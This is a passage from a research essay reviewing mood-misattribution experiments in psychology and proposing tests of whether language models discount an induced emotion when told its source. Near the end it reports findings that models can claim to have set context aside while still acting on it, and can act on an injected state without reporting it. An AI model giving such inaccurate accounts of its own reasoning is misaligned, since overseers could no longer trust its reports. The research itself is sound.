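Moods should spill over more easily than emotions such as anger, because an angry person usually knows what the anger is about. Asking people to name their emotion can also draw attention to its cause. Keltner, Locke and Audrain found in 1993 that labeling a feeling with specific emotion terms removed its influence on unrelated judgments as effectively as misattribution instructions did. A questionnaire meant to confirm that an induction worked can therefore remove the effect the researchers want to measure. If the people in Peng and colleagues' gratitude experiment rated their gratitude before answering the tariff questions, this could help explain why gratitude did not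 change their answers.

### The soundproof room

Schwarz and Clore (1983), in *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being*, first tested the theory on 61 undergraduates in a small, dark, soundproofed room. They told some students that previous participants had complained of feeling "depressed" and "kind of tense" in the room, told others that previous participants had felt "elated" and "kind of high", and told the rest nothing about its effects.

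Schwarz and Clore's retrospective *Mood as Information* (2003) describes an experiment presented as a study of memory for sounds. Students listened to short piano sequences and then had to wait 25 minutes for a recognition test. To fill the time, the researchers asked them to help develop a questionnaire by describing a happy or sad event from their lives in great detail. The students then rated their satisfaction with their lives on a scale where 11 meant very satisfied. A control group rated its satisfaction without a mood induction.

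| Induction | Told the room makes people tense | Told nothing about the room | Told the room makes people elated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy event | 9.6 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Sad event | 8.6 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| None (control) | not tested | 8.9 | not tested |

Describing a sad event lowered satisfaction by 3.2 points relative to the control group, but by only 0.3 points when students could blame the room. Their reasoning can be modeled as subtraction. If *f* is the feeling a student notices and *s* is the feeling she thinks the room produces, she treats *f* − *s* as her reaction to her life. A sad student who believes the room is depressing has little sadness left to attribute to her life. If she believes the room is elating, *s* is positive, so *f* − *s* is more negative than *f*, and her satisfaction should fall further. It did fall, from 5.7 to 4.4, which Schwarz calls augmentation, but with about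 nine students in each group, the difference was not statistically reliable.

The subtraction fails for the happy students. Those who believed that the room was elating should have been less satisfied than those who knew nothing about the room, but on average they were more satisfied. The researchers first suggested that sad moods need more explanation because most people feel mildly good most of the time. In that case, looking for an explanation should distract sad people from other tasks, yet later experiments found that they examined arguments more carefully than happy people did. Schwarz now thinks that sadness encourages the analytical thinking that discounting requires. A simpler explanation may be that happiness had no effect for the students to discount, since the table shows that happy students who had heard nothing about the room were no more satisfied than the control group.

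Priming does not easily explain the sad students' answers. All of them had just described a sad event in detail, so sad memories and words were active whatever they believed about the room. Those who expected the room to depress them had also heard some extra negative words. Priming therefore predicts that this group would be the least satisfied of the three sad groups, but it was the most satisfied.

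### The weather survey

For a more natural test, Schwarz and Clore had an interviewer telephone students on sunny or rainy days. The sunny days were the first two of spring after a long gray period, and the rainy days came several days into a later spell of bad weather. The interviewer pretended to be calling from out of town. In some of the 84 interviews, she first asked, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" In others, she said the study was about how the weather affects people's moods, and in the rest she did not mention the weather.

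When the interviewer did not mention the weather, students were more satisfied with their lives on sunny days than on rainy ones. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) puts the gap at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, or about one standard deviation. Mentioning the weather eliminated the gap by raising satisfaction on rainy days, but there was no discounting effect on sunny days. Lumen Learning's textbook chapter *Social Cognition and Affect* adds that the weather still influenced students' moods after the interviewer mentioned it. The reminder evidently changed how students used the feeling without removing it.

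### The replication record

Large surveys have found much smaller effects of weather on life satisfaction, or none. Lucas (2018), in *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being*, describes a 2013 study in which he and Lawless found no evidence of a systematic effect in data from almost a million Americans. According to Simonsohn, they also found no larger effects on unseasonably sunny or cloudy days, or on days when the weather differed from that of the preceding days. Simonsohn describes the effect in an Australian survey with 90,000 observations as basically zero.

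Other surveys do find an effect. *How weather conditions affect well-being* (2025) cites a German study by Kämpfer and Mutz that linked good weather to higher life satisfaction. PsyPost's *Can sunshine make you happier?* reports a small but consistent association in a survey matched to records from 824 weather stations. These findings make a small effect credible, but 1.7 points is too large to be credible. Simonsohn notes that people who married in the past year and people who were widowed differ by only about 1.5 points on the same scale.

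Schwarz objected in an email to Simonsohn that the 1983 study was about misattributed mood, not about weather or life satisfaction, and that the surveys did not even measure mood. Schwarz and Clore's published reply, *Evaluating Psychological Research Requires More Than Attention to the N* (2016), also discusses how closely mood follows the weather and how intense the mood is. Their objections are reasonable because ordinary weather barely affects mood. Yarkoni (2015), in *The mysterious inefficacy of weather*, cites a study of ten million Facebook users in which rain reduced positive posts and increased negative posts by about 1 percent each. Weather surveys therefore provide little evidence about how a strong mood affects judgment.

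However, the same fact makes the original result harder to believe, because if weather affects satisfaction only through mood, a huge effect on satisfaction requires a huge effect on mood. The carefully chosen days in the 1983 experiment might have had such an effect, but Simonsohn points out that the gap came from the rainy days, which followed several similar days, rather than from the long-awaited first days of sunshine.

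Experiments that induce a mood directly are a better test. Lucas describes nine replications by Yap and colleagues (2017), each with five to ten times as many participants as the original studies. Most found no significant effect of mood on life satisfaction, and the average effect was about 0.15 standard deviations. The earlier experiments averaged 11 participants per group and typically reported effects of 1 to 2.5 standard deviations.

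Those earlier figures are at least as large as the effects that mood inductions typically have on mood itself. If an induction changes mood by one standard deviation, and each standard deviation of mood changes satisfaction by 0.3 standard deviations, the induction should change satisfaction by only 0.3 standard deviations. The effect on satisfaction can equal the effect on mood only if people base their answer on almost nothing else.

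A true effect of 0.15 would also make discounting very hard to detect. The simplest test has four groups, one for each of two moods with and without a named source. If each group has *n* people, the difference between the two mood effects has a standard error of √(4/*n*) standard deviations. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Even if naming the source removed the mood effect completely, the true difference would be only 0.15. Setting 2.8 × √(4/*n*) = 0.15 gives about 1,400 people per group.

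Life satisfaction may be a poor test of the theory, because people know a lot about their own lives and the theory predicts that feelings count for less when other information is available. Schwarz lists later experiments on other judgments, including evaluations of products, in which misattribution instructions removed the influence of mood. But most of that work comes from a period when small samples and flexible analysis were common. *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements* (2021) found that induced moods had little or no effect on people's reports about their working conditions, health and personality, although they may have affected answers to a few individual questions.

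Simonsohn says that the weak effect of weather does not prove the theory wrong. It remains plausible that people sometimes use a feeling as evidence, but the two classic experiments do not reliably show how much a mood changes a judgment or how completely a reminder removes the change.

### When naming the source does not work

Even if the theory is right, some people won't discount a mood after learning its source. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2016) reviews a 1998 study by Gasper and Clore in which chronically anxious people kept relying on their current mood after the researchers had drawn attention to its true source. Perhaps people who feel anxious in many situations find the feeling informative whatever set it off this time. People who usually pay little attention to their feelings did not discount either, it seems because the reminder made them notice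 a mood they would otherwise have ignored. A failure to discount is therefore not evidence that a person has no feeling.

People can discount a feeling while still having it. Västfjäll and colleagues also cite work in which knowing the source of a mood limited the mood's influence on judgments but did not change electrical activity in the facial muscles, a physical sign of emotion. This fits the weather survey, where mood continued to vary after the reminder.

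Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Regulatory Focus and Emotions on Information Preferences*, looked for a similar split between deliberate choices and automatic associations. After 64 students recalled a happy or sad event, a questionnaire drew their attention to it as a possible cause of their feelings. They then chose between practical information, such as economic news, and entertainment. Mood no longer significantly affected these choices, but it still affected a timed test of which kind of information the students associated with good things. That effect depended on whether an earlier task had focused them on gains or losses.

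This is weaker evidence of discounting than it sounds. In an earlier experiment without the questionnaire, sad students scored 0.25 points higher than happy students on preference for practical information. With the questionnaire, the gap was 0.22. The first gap was just statistically significant and the second just missed significance, but they were nearly the same size.

Discounting can also go too far. Schwarz argues that people who distrust a feeling turn to other information if they have any, and otherwise may guess how much the feeling has biased them and adjust for it, usually by too much. An interviewer who knows that a miserable morning has put her in a bad mood might rate a job candidate too generously. A reminder of where a mood came from can therefore weaken, remove or reverse the mood's influence, and all three results are compatible with the theory.

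### Mistaking the cause of arousal

Psychologists were studying misattribution well before the mood experiments. In 1962, Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer injected students with adrenaline, which makes the heart race, and told only some of them to expect that effect. Each student then spent time with a confederate who acted either playful or angry. Schachter and Singer reported that students who had no explanation for their arousal were more likely to take on the confederate's emotion. In 1979, Marshall and Zimbardo failed to reproduce the result, as did Maslach in separate work. In their experiments, unexplained arousal tended to feel unpleasant even in cheerful company.

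These failures count against the idea that the same arousal can become any emotion, depending on the situation. Affect-as-information makes only the weaker claim that people can be wrong about what caused a feeling. In a 1985 experiment, Schwarz, Servay and Kumpf tested this with a frightening message and a pill. The message did not affect the attitudes of people who thought the pill had made them aroused, but it had more influence than usual on people who expected the pill to calm them.

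The affect misattribution procedure, which Keith Payne and colleagues introduced in 2005, uses much briefer events. A person sees a pleasant or unpleasant picture for a fraction of a second, followed by an unfamiliar Chinese character, and judges how pleasant the character looks. People tend to judge characters more favorably after pleasant pictures. The average effect in the original paper was 1.25 standard deviations, which is very large for a priming task. The usual explanation is that the picture produces a slight feeling, which the person mistakes for a reaction to the character.

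Researchers disagree about whether people are aware of this influence. Bar-Anan and Nosek reported in 2012 that the effect was much stronger in people who said they had intentionally rated the pictures instead of the characters. Payne and colleagues replied in 2013 that people may invent the intention afterwards, when they have to explain on a questionnaire why they gave answers that happened to match the pictures. If Bar-Anan and Nosek are right, some of the effect is not misattribution, because a person who deliberately rates the picture has not mistaken the source of the feeling.

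Researchers also dispute whether the procedure measures "hot" feelings or "cold" knowledge of what the pictures mean. A photograph of a puppy has a pleasant meaning and may also produce a pleasant feeling, so it cannot separate the two. Blaison, Imhoff and colleagues (2012), in *The Affect Misattribution Procedure*, instead used angry faces, which signify anger but are more likely to make the viewer feel fear. They asked 150 German students whether each character evoked fear or anger. Students chose anger 63 percent of the time after an angry face, 58 percent after a gray square and 49 percent after a fearful face.

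The answers followed the meaning of the faces. Angry faces are more likely to frighten socially anxious students, so if feelings had been responsible, these students should have chosen fear after angry faces more often than less anxious students did. They did not, and two further studies also found no evidence of a role for feelings. The researchers acknowledge that the first study was better able to detect an effect of meaning than a difference between the two groups of students. The faces also appeared for only 75 milliseconds, which may have been long enough for students to recognize anger but too short to frighten them. Still, the results show that the procedure can work without a feeling.

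Loersch and Payne proposed an account in 2011 that covers both cases. A prime makes related content, either a feeling or an idea, more active, and the person then mistakes that content for a response to whatever they are looking at. In one version of the task, people guessed more often that a character stood for something animate after reading a word for something animate, although the words had no particular emotional meaning.

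This makes evidence for misattribution harder to interpret. Oikawa and colleagues found in 2011 that the picture's effect on ratings of the character disappeared when people rated the picture's pleasantness first. They concluded that rating the picture had tied the feeling to its true source, but it could equally have tied the *idea* of pleasantness to that source.

### People also discount concepts

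*Mood as Information* makes the same point about priming in general. People treat whatever comes to mind as relevant to what they are thinking about, but they are unlikely to use an idea once they realize that an earlier task put it there. Lombardi, Higgins and Bargh (1987) and Strack and colleagues (1993) primed concepts before people judged somebody's behavior. People unaware of the influence tended to judge the behavior in line with the primes. Awareness could push their judgments in the opposite direction, much as the interviewer in a bad mood might be too generous.

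Discounting alone therefore does not prove that a feeling was involved. If a reminder about the accident story brings someone's estimate of restaurant failures back to normal, she may have set aside either her unease or ideas of damage and loss. The same ambiguity would apply to a language model whose estimate returned to normal after a reminder.

People also discount feelings that aren't emotions, such as the difficulty of remembering something. In a 1991 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, people who recalled many examples of their own assertive behavior rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled only a few. Finding many examples was difficult, and they took the difficulty as a sign that they were not very assertive. When they could blame the difficulty on background music, the result reversed, and those who recalled more examples rated themselves as more assertive.

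### A pattern that would indicate a feeling

A better test is to tell people about a cause that could explain a feeling but not why a concept came to mind. The soundproof room comes close to this. A student who has just written about a funeral knows why she is thinking about funerals. If she is then told that the room makes people tense, she has a reason to ignore her low mood but no new reason to ignore those thoughts.

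Researchers could compare this with the opposite case by using two inductions. Sad music would produce a feeling while activating few specific ideas, and unscrambling sad sentences would activate ideas with little or no feeling. The two accounts make these predictions:

| What shifts the judgment | If people hear that the room causes sadness | If people hear that the sentence task put ideas in their heads |
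|---|---|---|
| A feeling, from sad music | The shift shrinks | The shift remains |
| Active concepts, from sad sentences | The shift remains | The shift shrinks or reverses |

If any warning about outside influences just made people more careful, both shifts would shrink in both columns. The comparison works only if both inductions change the judgment in the first place, and unscrambling sentences did not do so in Innes-Ker and Niedenthal's study. The researchers would also need to check that people don't expect a depressing room to cause depressing thoughts, because people who expected this would have a reason to discount the concepts too.

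Augmentation would be even more informative. If sad people hear that the room is uplifting and their mood then lowers their judgments *more*, neither general caution nor priming can easily explain it, because caution should weaken the effect and words such as "elated" should prime happier answers. The 1983 experiment came close to showing this, with satisfaction falling from 5.7 to 4.4, but it had too few students to establish it.

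The experiment also lacked control students who heard that the room was depressing. If people subtract the room's supposed effect from how they feel, these students should have taken feeling normal as a good sign and might have reported unusually high satisfaction. If their average had risen by about three points, as it did among sad students, sadness would still have lowered satisfaction by the same amount as before. The claim that blaming the room removed the effect of sadness depends on comparing sad students who had heard about the room with control students who had not.

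Signs of the feeling after a reminder are useful evidence that it continues only if a concept could not produce them. A person might still recognize the word "gloomy" quickly or describe herself as sad, but an active concept could cause both. Facial muscle activity is better evidence, but not perfect. Abbassi and colleagues note that unscrambling emotional sentences can also cause slight changes in the face.

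The assertiveness experiment suggests another design, in which the feeling and the content push a judgment in opposite directions. In that experiment, the content of the memories suggested that the person was assertive, while the difficulty of recalling them suggested the opposite. When people blamed the music for the difficulty, only the influence of the difficulty was removed, so the influence of the content became visible. In a later study, people who read someone else's list of arguments, and so had no difficulty producing them, were also more persuaded by longer lists. This comparison shows the effect of the content alone. Without it, the reversal could be just overcorrection.

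In a 1987 study by Schwarz and colleagues, students in an unpleasant room were less satisfied with their lives than students in a pleasant one, presumably because the room put them in a worse mood. But they were more satisfied with their own housing, presumably because even a modest dormitory looked good by comparison. If both results hold up in a large sample, telling students in the unpleasant room that it affects people's moods should raise their life satisfaction without changing their satisfaction with their housing.

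## Whether language models discount emotion when told its source

A person who attributes her mood to a gloomy room can stop treating the mood as evidence about her life. A language model could discount an emotion in this way only if it used something like a feeling as evidence, and it is unclear whether models do.

### Feelings as an input to choices

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose between 20 pence and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to 50 (very happy). The models also chose between gambles and guaranteed amounts from the same range.

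The models generally rated larger wins higher and larger losses lower, although most rated gains more intensely than equal losses, which people don't do in this task. But the ratings depended heavily on context. When GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated each amount in a separate conversation, a £12 win scored only about twice as high as a 20-pence win on the curves fitted to their answers. When they rated all the amounts in one list, it scored more than fifty times as high, close to the 60-to-1 ratio between the amounts.

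Marks and Vollberg then tried to predict these two models' choices from the models' own ratings. The ratings did not reliably predict choices better than the sums of money did. The ratings helped most when Kimi K2.5 could see its earlier ratings while choosing, but even then they predicted choices no better than a money-based formula fitted separately to each run.

These were anticipated feelings, meaning forecasts of how an outcome would feel, not moods induced in the models. A model could ignore such forecasts when it gambles and still give gloomier answers after reading a story about a crash. The results therefore count against only one way that feelings could affect a decision.

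Prompts that assign an emotion, like those Tak and colleagues used, come closer to a mood. But they state the emotion outright, so its source is obvious. The team, which includes Norbert Schwarz, suggests that future work use inductions that draw less attention to the emotion. Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether naming the source of an emotion weakens its effect on a language model.

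### How the test would work

Half of the conversations would begin with the icy-bridge story and half with a neutral story of similar length, perhaps about a driver who crosses the bridge safely. In half of each group, the user would add "The text above was a writing exercise" before asking about the restaurant chain. Let *E* be the average estimate after the emotional story and *N* the average after the neutral one, with a subscript of 0 for conversations without the remark and 1 for conversations with it. Discounting is the amount by which the remark shrinks the gap between the two stories:

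discounting = (*E*₀ − *N*₀) − (*E*₁ − *N*₁).

With invented numbers, the estimated chance of a loss might look like this:

| Story | No remark | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | 38% | 33% |
| Neutral | 31% | 29% |
| Gap | 7 points | 4 points |

The remark reduced the spillover from seven points to four, so discounting is three points, or a little under half of the spillover. In the accident conversations alone, the estimate fell by five points, but counting the whole fall as discounting would overstate the effect. Two of those points have nothing to do with emotion, because the remark also lowered the estimate after the neutral story.

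### Instructions to ignore a story

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used nearly this design in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*. They put short second-person stories before unrelated moral choices, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. In one negative story, a drunk man at a train station grabs your sleeve, and in a neutral one, you brush out an elaborate hairdo after a party. They then repeated the experiment with a standing instruction to ignore morally irrelevant context. The table shows how likely each model was, on average, to choose the action that follows the moral rule when the right answer was clear.

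| Model | Neutral story | Negative story | Gap | Neutral story, told to ignore | Negative story, told to ignore | Gap, told to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 98.79% | 86.09% | 12.70 | 98.68% | 95.89% | 2.79 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.71% | 66.51% | 9.20 | 72.14% | 64.16% | 7.98 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.91% | 95.81% | 2.10 | 95.59% | 92.53% | 3.06 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.64% | 98.75% | 0.89 | 99.56% | 98.87% | 0.69 |

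By the formula above, discounting was 9.91 points for Qwen, 1.22 for Llama, 0.20 for GPT-4.1 and −0.96 for Gemma. Only Qwen clearly discounted the negative stories.

Shaw and colleagues report that the instruction made the effect larger in both Gemma and Llama. In Llama, the drop after negative stories grew from 29.7 to 31.1 points when compared with no story, but it shrank when compared with neutral stories. Even a story about a hairdo lowered Llama's score by 20 points, so most of the 30-point drop was not due to emotion.

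Gemma's result depends on the scale. The instruction lowered its scores after every kind of story, which moved them away from the ceiling and left more room for differences in percentage points. In log-odds, the gap shrinks from about 0.72 to 0.56. This calculation is rough because it uses averages over many scenarios, but the apparent backfiring may be an artifact of measuring in percentage points.

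Even Qwen's result does not clearly show discounting. The prompts joined the story and the choice with the word "Later" and asked what "you" would do, so a model could reasonably treat the story as information about the person choosing. When allowed to reason before answering, Qwen3-4B did this in one case, suggesting that trouble with a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood. A model that ignores this information when told to is following an instruction about what evidence to use, and it need not have had any feeling to discount.

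Reasoning also shrank the gap, from 11.3 points to 1.2 on a sample of 50 scenarios. This resembles the claim that people need to think consciously to discount a mood. But if a model that reasons has already set the story aside, there is almost no spillover left for a remark about the emotion's source to remove, which makes the remark's effect hard to test.

### What else a remark could do

A user who says that a story was an exercise may seem to be hinting that the model should disregard it. The model might then adjust its answer to comply, without tracing any emotion to the story. Christian and Mazor (2026) studied how well models follow requests to disregard information in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B decisions such as whether to approve a loan, with and without the applicant's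 race and gender. The version without those details shows what the model would have decided without knowing them.

The table gives the average distance between a model's answers and its blind answers, in log-odds of "yes" against "no".

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Decide as if you didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |

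The instructions partly reduced the models' average bias for or against particular groups, but moved individual answers further from the models' blind answers. In a scholarship case, GPT-4.1 at first favored male applicants. When the researchers asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender, it disfavored them by a larger margin. Both models also became more likely to say "yes" when told to ignore the details. This is another reason to include the remark after neutral stories too in the source-naming test.

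A smaller average gap between answers given with and without the story can hide the fact that the model corrected some answers too much and others too little. The best check is to ask the same question in a fresh conversation with no story and compare the answers one by one. Psychologists can't do this with people, who can't un-read a story, so they have to infer overcorrection from group averages.

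The remark might also repeat the prime. "The accident story was an exercise" puts the word "accident" right next to the restaurant question. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, told nine open models not to mention a word and measured how likely the models were to produce it. The forbidden word tended to become more likely just after the instruction, especially when text on a related topic followed. The effect varied a lot between models, and GPT-OSS-20B showed little or none. Most of the nine are small or old, so current models may handle such instructions better.

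Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, measured activations and attention in Llama-3.1-8B as it followed similar instructions. A concept was easier to detect in the activations when the prompt forbade it than when the prompt left it out, though harder than when the prompt asked for it. On average, the model paid slightly less attention to the words for the concept when told to avoid it than when told to include it, but some individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up each layer's attention) paid them more. A remark about the accident story could thus increase some heads' attention to the story, even if the model's overall attention to it falls.

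Models can also comply in words alone. In the same study, banning a concept cut explicit mentions of it to zero, but Llama's text was still slightly closer in meaning to that concept (by 0.012 on a similarity scale) than text from prompts that never raised it. A model might similarly write that it is setting the accident aside and still answer 38 percent. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) found that models can also act on an artificially injected pain state without reporting it. The test must therefore measure the estimate itself, and a model's statement that it has discounted the story should not count as evidence that it did.

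Finally, calling the story an exercise may signal to the model that it should stop writing as the narrator. If the model gave a gloomy estimate because it was still writing as the shaken driver, the remark could bring the estimate back to normal. The affective-state account predicts the same change, so this result would not distinguish it from the persona account.

### Better remarks

Some of these problems are easy to reduce. Before the restaurant question, the user could paste the accident story and a bread recipe in random order, then add either "The first text was a writing exercise" or "The second text was a writing exercise". The two remarks are almost identical and neither contains an emotional word, but only one refers to the story. If the remark about the recipe shrinks the gap just as much, the model has become more cautious in general rather than discounting the story's influence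 specifically.

A remark about something irrelevant is a necessary control because irrelevant text can itself affect a model's choices. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) compared informative and irrelevant context with the same grammatical form in medical triage decisions. The informative context had more than twice the effect of the irrelevant context in every model setup except Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning, which responded strongly to both. Even in the other setups, the irrelevant context could change choices significantly.

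To test whether the model is simply obeying a request, researchers could compare a remark that only names the emotion's source with a version that adds "Please don't let it affect your answer." If only the longer version reduces the spillover, the model needs a request to correct for the emotion. If both reduce it equally, obedience is a less likely explanation, though the model may still have interpreted the shorter remark as a request.

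Researchers should also test the same remark after an induction with no emotional content. In the school bus example, a researcher could add that the sentence about yellow was an exercise and see whether the model still mentions a school bus. If the remark removes the influence of a color as fully as it removes the influence of an accident, the result is not specific to emotion. A larger reduction for the accident would be more interesting, provided the two influences were about equally strong initially.

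Unemotional history can also push answers in an unexpected direction, away from earlier verdicts. In the most extreme cases in *AMEL* (2026), GPT-4.1 Nano, acting as a content moderator, rejected certain comments when it saw them on their own but approved them every time after ten turns of mostly negative verdicts. A remark that weakens this kind of contrast would move answers toward the earlier verdicts, so researchers need to record the direction of a shift as well as its size.

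### Detecting a state from earlier in the conversation

To correct for a story's effect on its estimate by the right amount, a model would need some access to how the story has changed its processing. It can reread the story, but the text doesn't show how much the estimate has shifted.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested a related ability in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They steered the model toward a concept, such as fear, love or bread, while it processed a short opening exchange with fixed wording. They then stopped the steering, leaving a trace of the concept only in the KV cache, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

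By default, the probability that the model answered "yes" was 0.3 percent after an injection and 0.2 percent without one. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states, those probabilities were 39.9 and 0.8 percent. The researchers also examined which answer each layer would favor if it were the last. Some late layers strongly favored "yes" after an injection, but the final two or three layers weakened that signal.

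The model also carried information about which concept had been injected. When the researchers asked it to choose from a list of nine, one late layer favored the right answer 89 percent of the time for death but never for cats or bread. This may not mean the model noticed anything. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that the injected concept might have stayed active and made its own name a likelier answer, which is close to ordinary priming. Answers to unambiguous factual questions hardly changed after an injection, so the effect was not a general tendency to say "yes". However, answers to some questions that commonly confuse the model, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 26 percentage points.

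The most important finding for the source-naming test is that results depended heavily on wording. A vague question about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient" worked far better than an accurate description of the injection, even without the document. In Llama-3.3-70B, the document that had helped Qwen lowered accuracy from 75 to 38 percent. If a model fails to discount emotion after one remark about its source, that is therefore only weak evidence that it can't discount at all, and researchers would need to try several wordings chosen in advance.

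Even if a model detects that an emotion was induced, it might not discount it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to recognize injected concepts and found that the models became more susceptible to steering.

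## Changes in how a task is processed

Naming the source of an emotion is one way to test whether an affective state caused a shift. Another is to look for a shift that semantic priming would not predict.

After the icy-bridge story, a model might describe a restaurant's accounts in gloomier words, as priming predicts. But suppose the user then asks it to choose an office chair from a list of twenty, and it compares three chairs instead of its usual eight. The story's vocabulary has no obvious connection with the number of chairs compared. The model's processing style has changed. Processing style is how a model handles a task, apart from any emotional content, such as broadly or narrowly, or by rule of thumb or analysis.

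### Scripts and stereotypes

Mood seems to affect how people process even unemotional material. Bless, Clore and colleagues (1996), in *Mood and the Use of Scripts*, studied scripts, which are general expectations about how a familiar event unfolds. Eighty-two students at the University of Illinois heard a recorded story about going out for dinner and later said which of 30 details it had contained. Either before the story or before the memory test, they spent 12 minutes writing about a happy or sad event in their lives. Happy students wrongly recognized 58.2 percent of the details that were typical of a restaurant visit but absent from the story, compared with 45.2 percent for sad students. Mood made no reliable difference for details that were not typical of a restaurant.

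Bless and colleagues tested whether happy people rely on scripts because they put in less effort. They had 61 students in Heidelberg listen to stories about a tram ride and a phone call while searching rows of letters for every "d" with two dashes. Less effort should have lowered scores on the letter task, but happy students averaged 376.8, against 336.8 for students in a neutral mood and 322.9 for sad students. When students did only the letter task, mood made no reliable difference. In another experiment, with 80 students, the happy group again did better on the letter task when the stories contained few unusual details (371.4 versus 316.1), but not when they contained many (269.3 versus 277.8). Relying on a script apparently frees attention for other things, as long as events follow the script.

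Priming does not easily explain these results. Remembering a happy event may activate pleasant ideas, but the routine steps of making a phone call are not especially pleasant.

Stereotypes are also general expectations. Bodenhausen (1994), in *Happiness and stereotypic thinking in social judgment*, reports that happy people judged others more stereotypically, and that neither distraction by happy thoughts nor excitement seemed to be the reason. The effect disappeared among people who expected to be held accountable for their judgments, so happy people could avoid stereotypes when they had a motive to.

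Unpleasant emotions differ in how they affect judgment. *Negative affect and social perception* (Bodenhausen, 1994) describes experiments in which angry people made more stereotyped judgments than sad people, who did not differ from people in a neutral mood. Angry people also relied more on a speaker's credibility when deciding whether to agree with an unpopular position. If a language model had humanlike emotional states, anger should therefore make it use more rules of thumb, but sadness should not.

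### Mood and the strength of priming

Mood may also change how strongly words prime each other. Storbeck and Clore (2008), in *The Affective Regulation of Cognitive Priming*, used words that varied independently in valence and category, as Storbeck and Robinson had done. They played 223 students 12 minutes of cheerful Mozart or mournful Mahler and gave each student one of three priming tasks. In a separate experiment, 46 students did all three tasks without music. The table shows how many milliseconds faster people responded when the prime and target matched. The no-music figures are converted from the published logarithms.

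| Task | What prime and target share | Happy music | Sad music | No music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the word good or bad? | Valence | 49 | 0 | 31 |
| Is it an animal or a texture? | Category | 20 | −5 | 17 |
| Is it a word or a nonword? | Category | 30 | 11 | 47 |

Priming was weak or absent after sad music. Students who heard no music showed roughly normal priming (though only marginally in the animal task), so Storbeck and Clore conclude that sadness suppresses priming rather than happiness creating it. An activated idea of sadness might make "funeral" easier to recognize, but it would not explain why "kitten" becomes a weaker prime for "rat".

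This makes the strength of priming a possible measure of mood. A researcher could give a language model a sad story or a neutral one of the same length, measure how much "doctor" raises the log-odds of "nurse", and repeat the test with several hundred unemotional word pairs. If sad stories consistently weakened the effect, the activation of sad concepts would not obviously explain it.

The human result, however, is too uncertain to serve as a benchmark. Storbeck and Clore excluded 23 of the 223 students because their reported moods did not match the music, which, as they acknowledge, partly undoes the random assignment. Even after these exclusions, the "sad" students rated their mood at around five on a seven-point scale, slightly on the happy side. The differences in priming between the two moods had p-values of .032, .036 and .04 in the three tasks, all just below the usual threshold of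 .05, which is a reason for caution about how well the effect would replicate.

Other studies give a mixed picture. Storbeck and Clore cite a 2002 experiment by Corson in which happy people showed priming but neither sad people nor people in an induced neutral mood did. They suggest that most people are mildly happy by default, so that making them feel neutral has much the same effect as making them sad. This is plausible, but it does not fit a 1996 study by Hesse and Spies, who found priming in a negative mood and not in a neutral one. (They left more time between the words, so expectation may have played a larger part.)

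More supportive evidence comes from Lemonnier and Alexopoulos, whose work Rohr and Wentura describe as a conceptual replication. They used music or facial posture to change people's feelings from trial to trial, and found evaluative priming in the neutral and positive conditions but not in the negative ones. A similar pattern appears in memory errors. People who study a list of related words often "remember" a related word that was not on it. *Negative mood state impairs false memory priming when problem solving* describes two experiments from 2005 in which Storbeck and Clore found that a negative mood reduced these errors, while a positive mood left them at about the normal level.

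### When the effect of mood reverses

Psychologists long associated happiness with attention to the whole and sadness with attention to the parts. In 2002, Gasper and Clore showed people figures such as a triangle made of small squares and asked which of two other figures each one resembled more. Sad people were less likely than happy people to choose by overall shape. But Kinley (2015) notes in *Mood and Cognition in Context* that such effects are inconsistent across studies.

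*The affective control of thought* (Huntsinger, Isbell and Clore, 2014) proposes an explanation for the inconsistency. In this account, a good mood is a signal to continue with whatever way of thinking is currently dominant, and a bad mood is a signal to stop, so no mood has a processing style of its own. People usually see a whole figure before its parts, so happiness normally favors the whole. If focusing on the parts has become dominant, happiness should favor the parts instead. The textbook chapter *Positive Emotions* reports a 2012 experiment by Isbell, Clore and a different colleague in which mood's effect on impressions of other people depended on context in this way.

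The account also fits the results on scripts and priming, because people follow scripts and connect related words by default. But it can explain almost any result after the fact. If sad people attend to the whole, a researcher can always say that attending to details must have been the dominant style. The account is testable only if the researcher establishes the dominant style before inducing the mood.

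Measures of style can also be too flexible. Martinie, Almecija and colleagues (2017), in *Incidental mood state before dissonance induction affects attitude change*, showed 116 French students sad, neutral or happy films and had them write an essay supporting a four-year degree, which they opposed. People usually move toward a position they have agreed to defend. After neutral films, students given a choice about writing the essay shifted by 1.82 points on a ten-point scale, and those given no choice shifted by 0.64. After sad films, the two groups shifted almost equally, by 1.00 and 1.04 points.

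Martinie and colleagues attribute this to students thinking more systematically in a bad mood, which left them fewer mental resources for changing their attitudes. Their stylistic evidence is that students wrote fewer clauses after sad films than after happy ones (7.15 versus 8.55, adjusted for the number of sentences). But a shorter or simpler essay is a very indirect sign of careful thought, and a student in a bad mood may just have less to say.

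### Anger in a gambling game

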